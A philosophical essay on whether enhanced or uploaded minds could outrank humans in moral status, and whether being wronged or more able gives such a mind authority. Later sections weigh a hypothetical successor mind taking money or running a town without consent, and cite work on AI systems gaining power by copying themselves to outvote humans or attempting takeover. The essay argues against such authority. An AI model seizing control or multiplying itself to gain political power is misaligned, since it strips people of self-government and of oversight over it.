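In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguished "super-beneficiaries", which gain unusually large benefits from resources, from "super-patients", which have higher moral status than humans. A digital mind might be a super-beneficiary because it is cheap to run, because its pleasures are more intense than ours, or because it fits more experience into each hour. Andreas Mogensen questioned the last reason in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), arguing that we have no good account of felt duration on which feeling longer makes a pleasure better or a pain worse. If he is right, a transformed mind's greater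 speed doesn't by itself make an hour of its pleasure worth a thousand hours.

The old objection to favouring such minds is Robert Nozick's "utility monster", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster gains so much more happiness from other people's sacrifices than they lose that a policy of maximising total happiness would sacrifice everybody to it. Amartya Sen gave a more realistic example in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). If a disabled man gets half as much enjoyment from any given income as his healthy neighbour, the same policy gives him less money, although he is already worse off. Anyone who thinks this is unfair has a reason to doubt that the donor should choose the successor.

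A donor who always gave to whoever would gain most would also create a bad incentive, because the successor could win the next gift by paying its engineers to make it more sensitive to pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom thought a compromise might require very little sacrifice. If digital minds made the world enormously rich, super-beneficiaries could have 99.99 percent of the resources and humans the remaining 0.01 percent. Someone who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would get nearly everything they asked for, and humans could still be far richer than they are now. Jeff Sebo argued on a related question in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that we should not assume that humans always take priority over other beings. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise works when there is plenty to share, but it can't help a firefighter who can carry only one of two victims.

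All these cases concern help that neither party already has a right to. Nora's brother is entitled to his $50,000 even if he will waste it, and the successor cannot keep it on the grounds that spending it on computing time would do more good. The employer owes no more than $200,000, even if the successor would use extra money well. Abilities do affect compensation when they affect the size of the loss. A driver who breaks a pianist's finger may owe her more than he would owe a singer, and anyone who destroyed a year of the successor's work might owe it a great deal.

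### Could any mind rank above a person?

Higher status would be harder for humans to accept, because our interests would count for less even when we had just as much to lose. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued against the possibility of such a status in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He prefers a respect-based view, which goes back to Kant and holds that persons have a special status because they can act on reasons and hold one another accountable. Once someone has this ability, having more of it doesn't raise their status. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?*, compares this to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights. On this view, the successor would be a very able person with the same status as any other.

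Buchanan's view explains why a professor doesn't outrank a slow student. It also explains why the threshold matters. If you can respond to reasons, other people should normally argue with you before they force you to do something, and they can blame you for what you do. Buchanan doubts that responding to reasons better could matter comparably. But his view requires equality to hold however far abilities rise above the human range, and our experience of equality is limited to that range.

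Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, tries to use this gap by distinguishing strong thresholds, above which no improvement matters, from weak ones, above which large improvements matter but moderate ones don't. A language school might put everyone with a fair knowledge of Spanish in the intermediate class, though some know more than others, and still have an advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans could be equals and there could still be "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons.

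This shows that equality among humans is compatible with a higher status, but not that a higher status exists. Neiders points out that whether it does depends on whether the underlying ability is all or nothing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for example, thought that persons can have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes. Getting better at this doesn't seem to turn anyone into a different kind of being.

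Agar argues from the three levels of moral status we already recognise. Rocks have none, sheep have some, and persons have more. He thinks practical reasoning can improve without limit, so it would be surprising if there were no level above ours. He admits that we can't describe this level, but says we should expect that, since anyone who fully understood the reasoning it required could already do it. He thinks we should instead defer to sincere minds that are cleverer than ours, just as he believes that 0.999 recurring equals 1 because better mathematicians do, even though it seems absurd to him.

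His sample is very small, and it includes rocks only because they have no moral status. The steps we know about also involve a difference in kind: sheep can suffer, unlike rocks, and people can demand a justification, unlike sheep. Greater skill at something we can already do gives little reason to expect another step. The comparison with mathematics is also too generous, because mathematicians can offer proofs for others to check and gain nothing if 0.999 recurring equals 1. A mind that claims to outrank us is judging its own case, and it could be biased even if it is sincere.

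DeGrazia imagines post-persons in 2145 who usually know ten or twelve languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it, and treat weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They might regard us as unreliable moral agents, much as we regard animals as not being moral agents at all. DeGrazia answers the objection that we are at least somewhat accountable by replying that a well-trained dog is too, since we can expect it to come when called. He therefore thinks post-persons would be about as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals.

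The dog is the weakest example in this argument. Buchanan replies that even the cleverest dog is not accountable for reasons, and that DeGrazia hasn't said where a second threshold would lie. DeGrazia's other example, a young child whom we expect not to hit other children, is better. A four-year-old can sometimes see that hitting hurts her brother and stop for that reason, although we don't yet treat her as a full moral agent. If the ability to respond to reasons develops gradually, Buchanan has to explain why he draws the line where he does.

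DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up ranks of moral status. On what he calls the interests model, every being that can feel has equal moral status, and we should treat beings differently only because their interests and circumstances differ. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the people may throw the dog overboard because it has less to lose.

Thomas Douglas objected that this gives humans little protection. Post-persons could have more and stronger interests than we do, and so have larger claims even if everyone had equal moral status. The successor would still have a much stronger claim in both the rescue and the gift cases. Douglas also pointed out that disliking a lower status is no evidence that we don't have one.

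### A new ability or more of an old one?

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvements to our existing abilities. But enough improvements together might produce a new ability, as he thinks happened when animals evolved into persons. He suggests two candidates. The first is free will that prior causes don't determine, which many people believe puts humans above animals. If we don't have it but enhanced minds did, they would have what we had thought put us above animals. The second is the ability to directly experience what other people are feeling while still reflecting on it from one's own point of view, which might be better for moral judgement than empathy.

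McMahan also explains what a higher status could mean in practice. Most people don't think persons are strictly inviolable, because they would accept killing one innocent person to save enough others. Suppose the number needed is about a thousand. McMahan finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person might be permissible if it saved only 900 or 950 enhanced people, and that killing one enhanced person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

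But he also assumes that the enhanced people live longer and are capable of much greater wellbeing, so they have more to lose, which might explain these numbers without any difference in moral status. To test status alone, we would have to imagine an enhanced person and an ordinary one who each have one equally good year left to live. It is much less obvious in that case that it should be harder to justify sacrificing the enhanced person.

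Ranking minds by ability also raises a problem about equality among humans. Some people have cognitive disabilities so severe that their mental abilities are no higher than a chimpanzee's. If we think we would be the equals of minds that exceeded us by more than we exceed animals, this supports treating these people as our equals too. It is harder to explain why they are our equals if we would not be the equals of those greater minds. McMahan accepts that his speculations prove nothing, but he suspects that a single threshold with all of us just above it is too convenient to be true.

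Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that anyone who accepts the respect-based view must give post-persons a higher status than ours. If full status is the highest there is, their arrival would show that we had only partial status. But Terrill defines post-persons as having higher status, so Buchanan can agree that any such beings would outrank us and still deny that enhancement would ever produce one.

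Michael Hauskeller thinks we should not expect enhanced minds to have higher moral status. He treats talk of status as mostly shorthand for differences in ability that strike us as morally relevant. We say a rock has no status, for example, because nothing we do can hurt it. On this view, superior abilities don't automatically bring higher status, because somebody has to show that they are morally relevant. Hauskeller's argument is weakest against McMahan, whose enhanced minds might have an ability we would recognise as relevant if we saw it.

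*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) argues that enhancement could lower a mind's moral status, because status depends on vulnerability and enhanced people will become less vulnerable as they gain control over their own mental states. On this view, a successor that could switch off its pain would count for less than the woman the employer poisoned. The argument confuses how easily someone can be hurt with how much it matters if they are. A boxer who barely feels a punch has less to complain about than you would, but that doesn't mean he matters less.

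The successor's case for higher moral status is fairly weak. It thinks much faster and knows much more than we do, but these are improvements in abilities we already have. To show that it outranks us, it would need a new ability as morally important as the ability to suffer or respond to reasons.

### Would it be wrong to raise a mind's status?

Agar believes that we shouldn't risk creating post-persons even if they would treat us exactly as we deserved. We may sometimes sacrifice a few people in a "supreme emergency", such as by sending workers into a failing nuclear reactor to save a town, but we may not kill people in medical experiments merely to secure a large benefit, although we do this to monkeys. Agar thinks that persons have this protection because nobody ranks above them. If post-persons existed, they might be entitled to experiment on us. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons,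 so we can avoid this danger by not creating them.

The argument depends on the claim that our rank protects us, but our ability to reason may protect us instead. Creating a post-person wouldn't take that ability away from anyone. Agar supports his explanation by pointing out that we feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys in research. But carrots and monkeys also lack the relevant ability to reason, so these examples fit both explanations.

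Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds another gap in Agar's reasoning, which expects post-persons to leave us worse off because humans have left monkeys worse off. Humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. A fair comparison would require knowing how monkeys would fare if people did to them only what morality allows and gave them whatever compensation it requires.

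Even uncompensated harm might be outweighed. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the people would have rich lives, and it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. This is less persuasive if the observer is one of us. A couple usually isn't entitled to harm their neighbours in order to have a child, however good the child's life will be.

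Douglas had earlier rejected Buchanan's reply to the worry about higher status. He argued instead that post-persons might make ordinary people easier to sacrifice without making the overall distribution of protection worse, since other beings would gain protection. But people usually complain about their own losses rather than about distributions. Nora's brother could reasonably object to losing protection even if his loss was smaller than the successor's gain.

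Douglas's point about the person who changes is more useful in Nora's case. If she survived the twenty steps and they raised her status, she gained protection against sacrifice, but if she didn't survive, somebody else gained it. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) also considers whether enhanced beings might be entitled to set up political systems too complex for the rest of us to take part in.

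Crutchfield argues in *Engendering Moral Post-persons* that we should want post-persons because they would be morally better than the best humans, such as Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life to hide Jews from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov. Even if post-persons were entitled to sacrifice us, someone like Socha wouldn't do it for personal gain. But this is reassuring only if enhancement improves people's characters, and Nora's engineers might have improved only her intelligence. Even a mind that puts others first might put the interests of a million other post-persons ahead of ours.

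### Which status counts, then or now?

Suppose, despite these doubts, that step twenty gave the successor twice the moral status of a human. The employer poisoned Nora when she was an ordinary person. When the successor asks for redress, it might say that the employer's victim turned out to count double.

If the claimant's present status determined how serious the wrong was, the employer's debt might rise from $200,000 to $400,000 on the day of step twenty, though the employer had done nothing more to her. Other victims would have a reason to enhance themselves before their trials. And if a poison caused dementia so severe that a worker lost the status of a person, the same rule would make the wrong less serious because the poison had done more damage.

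We don't normally treat a wrong as more serious because of the position its victim later holds. In many countries, assaulting a police officer is a more serious offence than assaulting a member of the public, but a man who punched a student doesn't become guilty of the more serious offence when the student joins the police. And if the successor is only Nora's heir, its own status doesn't affect the strength of her claim.

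It therefore makes more sense to judge Nora's five years of pain by her status at the time. The relevant time is when she suffered the harm, which may be much later than the act that caused it, as with McMahan's injured fetus. The successor has the flashbacks, so if it has double status, they may be a more serious wrong than they would have been for Nora. Removing them would still cost $30,000, but the employer would need a better excuse for not paying.

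The uplifted chimpanzee is a harder test because many people already believe that persons have a higher moral status than chimpanzees. Suppose the burns caused her 10 units of pain before the uplift, and her stiff hand has caused 20 more since. Suppose also that a unit of pain counts half as much in a chimpanzee as in a person.

| | Pain before the uplift | Pain since the uplift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
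| Her status when she felt each pain | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Her status now | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Equal pains count equally, whatever her status | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Only someone who ranks persons above animals has to choose between the first two rows. Under the interests model, equal pains matter equally, so it makes no difference when she became a person.

Judging the experiment by her present status could also make a permissible act wrong years later. Suppose the experiment led to a treatment that saved many children, and that this was enough to justify burning a chimpanzee but not a person. If her present status counts, the researchers' act was permissible until the engineers uplifted her, and then became wrong. Her earlier potential to become a person doesn't solve this problem because, as Terrill observes, we don't give an animal a higher status now just because somebody might enhance it later.

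If the researchers had planned the uplift from the start, they would have had a stronger reason to avoid injuring her hand, since a person would have to live with the injury. It is less clear that they would have had a stronger reason to prevent the pain. She might mind it once she learned of it, but people usually care much less about pain that is over. Parfit imagined a hospital patient who would rather learn that he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday than that he faces one hour of it later today.

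The case of the woman who had surgery as a newborn makes it harder to judge an act by the victim's status at the time. A newborn can't reason or hold anyone accountable, so if status depends on these abilities, operating on her without anaesthetic was less serious than doing the same to an adult in equal pain. Many people will find this unacceptable. One could answer that the surgeon's act was just as bad because the baby became a woman with full status.

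But suppose another baby had the same operation that morning, felt the same pain and died of an unrelated infection a week later. If later status is what makes the pain serious, the surgeon wronged that baby less, which can't be right. Similarly, the chimpanzee may have had a cage-mate who suffered identical burns and was never uplifted. The researchers did the same thing to both animals, and the engineers' later choice to uplift one doesn't make her burns worse than the other's. If both babies' pain mattered as much as an adult's, the better explanation is that equal pains count equally, or that babies already have full status.

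Becoming a person does change what the researchers owe the chimpanzee now. She can read the laboratory's records and ask why the researchers burned her. On the respect-based view, they owe a person an honest answer, which a chimpanzee couldn't have asked for or understood. Refusing to answer would be a new wrong, and how serious it was would depend on her status at the time. The employer is also still refusing to pay, and if the successor really has twice Nora's status, ignoring its letters is a more serious wrong than ignoring hers was, even though Nora and the successor claim the same $200,000.

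## Does having been wronged, or being more able, give a mind authority over others?

Suppose the employer keeps ignoring the successor's letters. The successor could probably take the $200,000 without asking, and it may think it is entitled to more than the money. The employer poisoned other workers too, and the town's inspectors did nothing. As a victim and by far the cleverest mind in town, the successor offers to run the company, and then the town, until it has put everything right.

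Even if the mind could do this, people might not have to obey it. The philosopher David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that a ruler without authority may still have enormous power. He compares power to a knife because people can use either one rightly or wrongly.

### From victim to ruler

The successor's lawyers might argue as follows.

1. The employer wronged Nora.
2. The successor holds her claim to redress.
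3. Whoever holds a claim to redress has a special say over it.
4. So the successor has a special say over what happens about the poisoning.
5. So other people must do what the successor decides.

The second step is doubtful for the same reasons that it is unclear who holds Nora's claim. Even if it is true, the third is true only in a limited way, because a victim's powers all concern a duty the wrongdoer already has. She can demand what he owes her, settle for less or let him off, and only she can forgive him. She can also choose some details, such as whether the apology is public or private.

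Authority can create new duties, as when a ship's captain gives a midshipman an order, but a claim to redress can't. The employer owes $200,000 because it poisoned Nora. It would not owe $300,000 if the successor asked for that instead, and it would not have to repaint its factory if the successor told it to. So even the successor's demand for the money is not a command. The successor has less power still over the town's dentist, who owes it nothing that it could demand or waive.

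If a claim to redress gave someone authority over others, the client Nora defrauded could rule the successor. Nearly everyone has some unsettled grievance, so nearly everyone would be entitled to give orders, and two victims of the same employer could order it to do opposite things.

### Punishing the employer without a court

The lawyers could try to repair the argument by pointing out that no court has helped their client. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), Locke thought that in a state of nature, where people have no common government, anyone may punish a wrongdoer to restrain him and deter others, but only the injured party may claim reparation. A magistrate can waive a criminal's punishment but cannot cancel what he owes the victim, who "alone can remit" it.

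This supports the successor's claim to the money, and Locke adds that other people may help a victim recover it. But he gives everyone an equal right to punish, so a victim has no greater right to do so than anyone else. The right to punish is also not a right to rule, because punishment must be proportionate to the offence and gives nobody "absolute or arbitrary power" over the offender.

Locke also says that an injured person may take "the goods or service of the offender". If the employer had no money, perhaps the successor could direct its factory until it had worked off the $200,000 debt, which would take 200 days at $1,000 a day. This is the closest a victim comes to ruling anyone, but the power covers only the offender and ends when the debt is paid. Locke also bases it on self-preservation, and a mind that can earn $200,000 in a minute hardly needs the repayment to survive.

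Locke knew that people are bad judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial to themselves and their friends, and revenge makes them punish too much. He saw government as the remedy, but he pointed out that an absolute monarch also judges his own case, with a multitude at his command and nobody to question him. Locke thought this was worse than having no government. If the successor took over the town to get redress, it would be in the monarch's position, and it would also be deciding how much it owed the client.

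A wronged mind might answer that the engineers removed its anger years ago, so it is less biased than any human judge. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's ruling because he owned shares in the canal company that won. The Lords didn't think the shares had influenced him. But the losing side has to be able to trust a decision without examining the judge's mind, and that is much harder when nobody else can follow how the judge thinks.

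The same principle rules out the employer as a judge. If every court refused to hear the case, the successor might be justified in taking the $200,000 itself, since Locke lets victims act where there is no government. Victims who do so are answerable to everyone else for their mistakes, so if the successor took $300,000, it would have to give $100,000 back.

### Can injustice create a right to self-government?

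Grave injustice can change who governs whom. Allen Buchanan argued in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) that a group may secede from a state as a last resort if the state persistently violates their basic rights. Christopher Heath Wellman, in *A Theory of Secession* (2005), would let a group secede even if it had suffered no injustice, as long as both the new state and the old one could perform the functions of a state.

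Nora's case doesn't meet Buchanan's conditions. She is one person, her employer is not a state, and a court could remedy the wrong by making the employer pay. But if a government let companies delete uploads at will, and no court would hear the uploads' complaints, the uploads might have a right to set up their own government.

If being wronged gave uploads a right, it would be a right to govern themselves. East Pakistan broke away and became Bangladesh in 1971, after the Pakistani army killed huge numbers of civilians there. Few people think the Bangladeshis also gained a right to govern West Pakistan. In practice, though, uploads would find it hard to govern only themselves. They run on computers in buildings that humans maintain, so a new state in a data centre would have to make rules for the technicians. Those technicians could reasonably demand a vote, or at least the option of working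 elsewhere.

Buchanan's right is also mainly a protection against ongoing danger. If the uploads became so powerful that no government could threaten them, they would have less need of a separate state, but they could still claim compensation for what the old government had done to them.

### Do victims know best?

A more modest argument starts from what victims know. A worker with the poison in her lungs may have noticed things about the factory that the inspectors missed, so perhaps victims should decide what to do about it. This argument draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that what people know depends partly on their place in society, that marginalised people are better placed to learn some things, and that researchers should take this into account.

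The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò does not dispute these ideas, but he objects to deferring to whoever seems to represent the victims. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes how Helen, a freelance journalist, offered him a story she had dropped because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor, and he had no more experience than Helen of the poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had grown up there, the two of them would probably never have been on the phone. The people others ask to speak for a group are often those whose lives have been least like the rest of the group's.

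The successor is an extreme case of this. It is the only one of the poisoned workers without lungs, yet it is the one everybody will listen to. It also remembers very little of the five years. Most of what it knows about Nora's illness comes from her medical files, which any doctor could read, so it lacks the special knowledge the argument depends on.

Other victims remember everything, but Táíwò doubts that suffering usually teaches people much. He writes that having survived abuse does not give him "a special right to speak, to evaluate, or to decide for a group". His view may underrate what some victims know. A patient can tell her doctor where it hurts and which drug made it worse, so the doctor should ask her.

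Táíwò's example of the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows both sides of this. The city changed its water supply in April 2014, and within a month residents were complaining that the water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. The residents were right, and they won by gathering evidence that other people could check, rather than by asking everyone to defer to them. They handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and worked with scientists who had laboratories. Their campaign eventually pushed the state towards a $600 million settlement.

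Victims' knowledge can give other people reasons to believe what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this theoretical authority and distinguishes it from practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe you are ill, but it is not an order. If victims' knowledge gave them a right to be obeyed, that right would come from knowing more, and the successor can make that argument without mentioning the poisoning.

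### Should you obey someone who knows better?

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the most influential account on which greater knowledge can justify authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he defends what he calls the service conception, on which authority is legitimate because it serves the people under it. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions. You must act better on the reasons you already have by following the authority than by not following it. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for yourself. And the authority must base its orders on your reasons.

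Suppose the poison has reached the river and Nora's brother has been drinking the water. He would choose the right dose of the antidote 60 percent of the time on his own and 90 percent of the time by following the successor's instructions. Raz's conditions then seem to give the successor authority over his dose. They don't give it authority over whom he marries, even if it could choose him a better wife, because choosing for himself is part of what makes a marriage worth having. And if it ordered a bigger dose to help its research, it would not be acting on reasons that apply to him.

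This authority would be narrow, and it would depend on the successor's ability, not on Nora's past. But it could grow large if the successor were more able in many fields. A mind that was better than humans at medicine, engineering and economics might seem entitled to direct most of what a government does.

Kirby asks whether the brother must also believe that the successor meets Raz's conditions. Raz's statement that "to exist authorities must be knowable" suggests that the brother must. This requirement would fit Raz's view that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgement. But Raz also thought that governments may promote good ways of life among citizens with false beliefs about what is good, and Kirby argues that Raz can't consistently hold both positions. If belief isn't necessary, the successor could have authority over people who think it is a fraud.

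In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) explains that obeying an expert is meant to make up for your own unreliability, which fails if you are just as unreliable at telling who the expert is. Suppose several minds claim to be the successor and give the brother instructions, and the impostors always give the wrong dose. If the successor is right 90% of the time and the brother alone is right 60% of the time, he does better by obeying only if he can pick out the real successor more than two thirds of the time (0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.6).

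Viehoff concludes that people must be better at recognising the expert than at judging the matter themselves, and usually quite a bit better. This is true if impostors are always wrong. If they were right 40 percent of the time, the brother would need to identify the successor only 40 percent of the time to do as well by deferring as by judging for himself, since (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.6. But someone who impersonated a trusted mind to gain power over people would probably be closer to the impostor who is always wrong.

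Political authority faces a further difficulty, because most of a community has to be bound by the same expert. People who know little about medicine, or disagree about it, can still agree that one doctor's patients live longer. But governments also have to settle moral questions, such as how much tax the rich should pay to support the sick. Viehoff argues that you can only check someone's record on such questions against your own considered views. People with different views will therefore pick different experts, and ten successors who disagreed about tax might each find their own supporters.

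They could agree to obey whichever mind ran on the biggest computer, much as a small child obeys her parents because they are her parents, not because she has assessed their judgement. Everyone would then follow the same mind, but few would have good reason to think it was wise.

### What makes you boss?

Estlund replies more directly to a mind that claims authority because it knows best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than you do about your appendix, but her right to take it out comes mainly from your consent. If you refuse, she can tell you that your decision is foolish, but she may not operate.

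Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund needs some other basis for political authority. He proposes that a justification for rule must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. It need not be acceptable to people who believe, for instance, that their race should rule the others. Even if the pope knows God's will, that doesn't entitle him to rule atheists, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it. People could reasonably doubt the successor's knowledge too.

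In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund granted that a majority bosses people too, and that bosses can be legitimate. But he doesn't think a majority is entitled to rule because it is bigger, and he compares it to a jury.

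A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours may not punish him themselves, even if one of them saw the crime. This is partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Nobody would owe the same respect to a verdict decided by a coin toss. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind us for similar reasons, because voting has some tendency to produce good decisions and is the best method that reasonable people can all accept, even if a few experts would do better.

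On this view, a successor that punished the employer after a fair trial ended in acquittal would be a vigilante, even if it was certain of the employer's guilt and was right. It could instead give the court its evidence and ask for an appeal. This is a real restriction on a mind that is usually right, and it will sometimes make things worse.

Estlund's argument may work only as long as people can reasonably doubt the successor, and a hundred years of perfect advice might make that doubt unreasonable. Even then, a town that trusted the successor that much could vote to put it in charge, and could vote it out again. If the successor insisted on ruling without a vote, it would give the town a new reason to doubt it.

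Emergencies are the best case for authority without consent. Estlund observes that we don't count consent given under threat, and wonders whether some refusals shouldn't count either. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and tells an unhurt passenger to help the wounded. The passenger refuses, but Estlund thinks he is still under her authority because it was wrong of him to refuse it. Similarly, if the poisoned river burst its banks and only the successor could coordinate the boats, people should do as it told them, but its authority would end once everyone was safe.

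The successor might instead try to earn a right to rule by being useful. Suppose it gives the town free medicine and electricity for ten years, then announces that everyone who stayed has accepted its government. David Hume rejected a similar argument about states. He compared people who stay in the country where they were born to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The man hasn't agreed to obey the captain just because he doesn't jump into the sea. The philosopher Lea Brilmayer imagined a window washer who swings in through the window during a board meeting, proposes a date for the next one and hears no objections. The board hasn't agreed to that date, because the window washer had no authority to propose it.

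### Deciding for the earlier Nora

Perhaps the successor can at least decide for Nora, since it came from her and knows far more than she did. Suppose the engineers run the file they saved before the first enhancement. The Nora who wakes up wants to marry a man she met at the hospital and to stay as she is. The successor is sure that both decisions are mistakes.

Some theories of wellbeing seem to make the successor the ideal judge. Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself, as you are now, if you were fully informed and perfectly rational. Philosophers call this improved version of you an ideal advisor, and the successor may be the closest anyone has come to having one.

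In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati doubted that an ideal advisor could do this job. To compare the lives open to you, the advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside, which takes more than a list of facts. Each life might take a different personality to appreciate, and some of these personalities exclude each other. Someone who has learned what it is like to be worldly, for example, can no longer know innocence as the innocent do. An advisor who had changed enough to appreciate all these lives might have a character you didn't recognise as yours, and you could then ask why its preferences should count for you.

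David Sobel raised the grimmer possibility in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a fully informed version of you might see your life as you would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead. The successor could easily feel this way about Nora, who needs an hour to read what it reads in a few seconds.

In Railton's theory, the advisor considers what it would want for you as you are, so a good advisor has to set its own tastes aside. People can do this to some extent. A wine expert who hates sweet wine can still choose a sweet one that her uncle will love. The successor may be able to do it for Nora if it cares about her, but greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will care.

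Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, says we can be justified in rejecting the authority of an enhanced judge who regards our love for a spouse, or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen, as worthless. But he makes an exception for people who expect to undergo radical enhancement, whom he compares to children. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive her reasons, because they expect her adult self to know better. Most children want to grow up, so it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will know.

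The exception applies to the original Nora, who had agreed to all twenty steps, but not to the Nora who has just woken up, at least once she decides to stay as she is. Agar accepts that children could escape the authority of their adult selves in the same way, by resolving not to grow up, though unlike Nora, a child can't keep that resolution.

Even where Agar's exception applies, it concerns whether a choice is good for the person who makes it, not who has the right to make it. Parents have the right to stop a child's wedding, but they lose it when she grows up. If a woman of fifty could travel back to her own wedding, her younger self would still have the right to go ahead, even if the older woman knew for certain that the marriage would be miserable. Likewise, the successor may warn Nora about her fiancé and refuse to pay for the honeymoon, but it can't forbid the wedding.

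### Offices, trusts and votes

People often have authority because of a position they hold. Viehoff separates the claim that we should obey experts from the claim that we should give them positions of authority. If a committee tries to appoint the wisest candidate but picks someone else by mistake, the person it picked still has the authority. So the successor could be the best possible head of the town's health department and still have no right to give the nurses orders until somebody appointed it.

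Suppose Nora already had a vote, a seat on the town council, 100 shares in the employer, and the job of trustee for $80,000 that her brother had set aside for his daughter's education.

| | If the successor is Nora | If the successor is somebody new |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in town elections | It keeps the vote while it counts as a resident | It can't inherit hers but may deserve its own |
| Council seat | It keeps the seat until the term ends | The seat is vacant |
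| Trusteeship | It remains trustee unless someone replaces it | It needs a new appointment |
| Shares in the employer | It keeps the shares and their votes | It gets both only if it inherits the shares |

A change of values doesn't normally end someone's term of office. British members of parliament can switch parties without giving up their seats, though many of their voters may feel cheated. If the successor is Nora, it could presumably stay on the council until the next election.

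The trust is a harder case. Nora's brother chose her because she knew and loved his daughter. The successor would invest the $80,000 far better, but if the girl wanted to leave school and train as a chef, the trustee would need to care what became of her. English law allows people to replace a trustee who is unfit or incapable, but the successor is not obviously either. People who set up trusts would be wise to say in advance what should happen if a trustee uploads.

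Life terms are reasonable only if lives are short. Federal judges in the United States can serve until they die, and an uploaded judge might serve for 4,000 years. Fixed terms would prevent this without anyone having to decide whether the judge was still the same person.

Nora's vote shouldn't depend on how much she remembers. In England, lacking mental capacity is not a legal bar to voting, so a woman with advanced dementia keeps her right to vote. If losing abilities doesn't take away your vote, it is hard to see why gaining them should give you a second one. John Stuart Mill, however, wanted to give educated people extra votes. He thought the wiser of two people has a claim to more influence, but admitted that "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

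A successor that isn't Nora may still deserve a vote of its own, because it must obey the town's laws, pay its taxes and live with the results of its elections. These reasons don't depend on the poisoning, so a new mind that nobody had harmed would have just as good a case.

Votes are harder to divide among copies than money is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that, if digital beings with moral standing had political rights, giving every instance of an AI system a vote would hand most power to whichever system copied itself fastest. If the successor doubled its number every day, it would outnumber a town of 50,000 voters on the sixteenth day. Dividing Nora's compensation among her branches stopped anyone from profiting by making copies, and the town could likewise make all the branches of one mind share a single vote. But ten copies that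 have lived apart for thirty years may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and it would be unfair to make them share one vote when human twins each have their own.

A waiting period might be a reasonable compromise. Parents with ten children eventually add ten voters, but it takes eighteen years, and the children rarely all vote the way their parents hoped. The town could let new copies vote only after they had lived separate lives for a similar time. It would have to count calendar years, because a copy that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would do eighteen years' worth of thinking in under a week.

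### A powerful claimant with a grievance

Nobody would be frightened of a retired machinist who sued the company that had poisoned her, but some people will want to deny any rights to a mind that can outthink the whole town. MacAskill and Moorhouse see risks in both granting and denying rights to AI systems. AI systems that could own property, sue humans and vote would start from a stronger position if they ever tried to take over, and humans might gradually lose influence to them even if they never tried. But AI systems that are free to pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive people or seize power.

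Conflict over these rights may be likely. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences. Respondents were asked to assume that the first digital mind was an AI system created by 2040, and to predict the situation ten years later. The median estimates were an 80 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would be demanding legal protection from harm, and a 70 percent chance that as many would be demanding civil rights such as self-ownership or the vote. The median forecast was that 50 percent of citizens would support basic protection and only 30 percent would support civil rights as well. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, and none of the forecasts was specifically about uploads.

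Refusing to pay the successor would do very little to make the town safer. The successor earns $200,000 a minute, or about $105 billion a year, so the employer's debt equals one minute of its income. If the court dismissed the claim because the claimant was too powerful, the successor would be just as powerful and would have a genuine complaint against the court. The town would do better to restrict what makes a mind dangerous, such as unlimited copying and control of essential services. Those restrictions should also apply to enhanced minds that have never been wronged.

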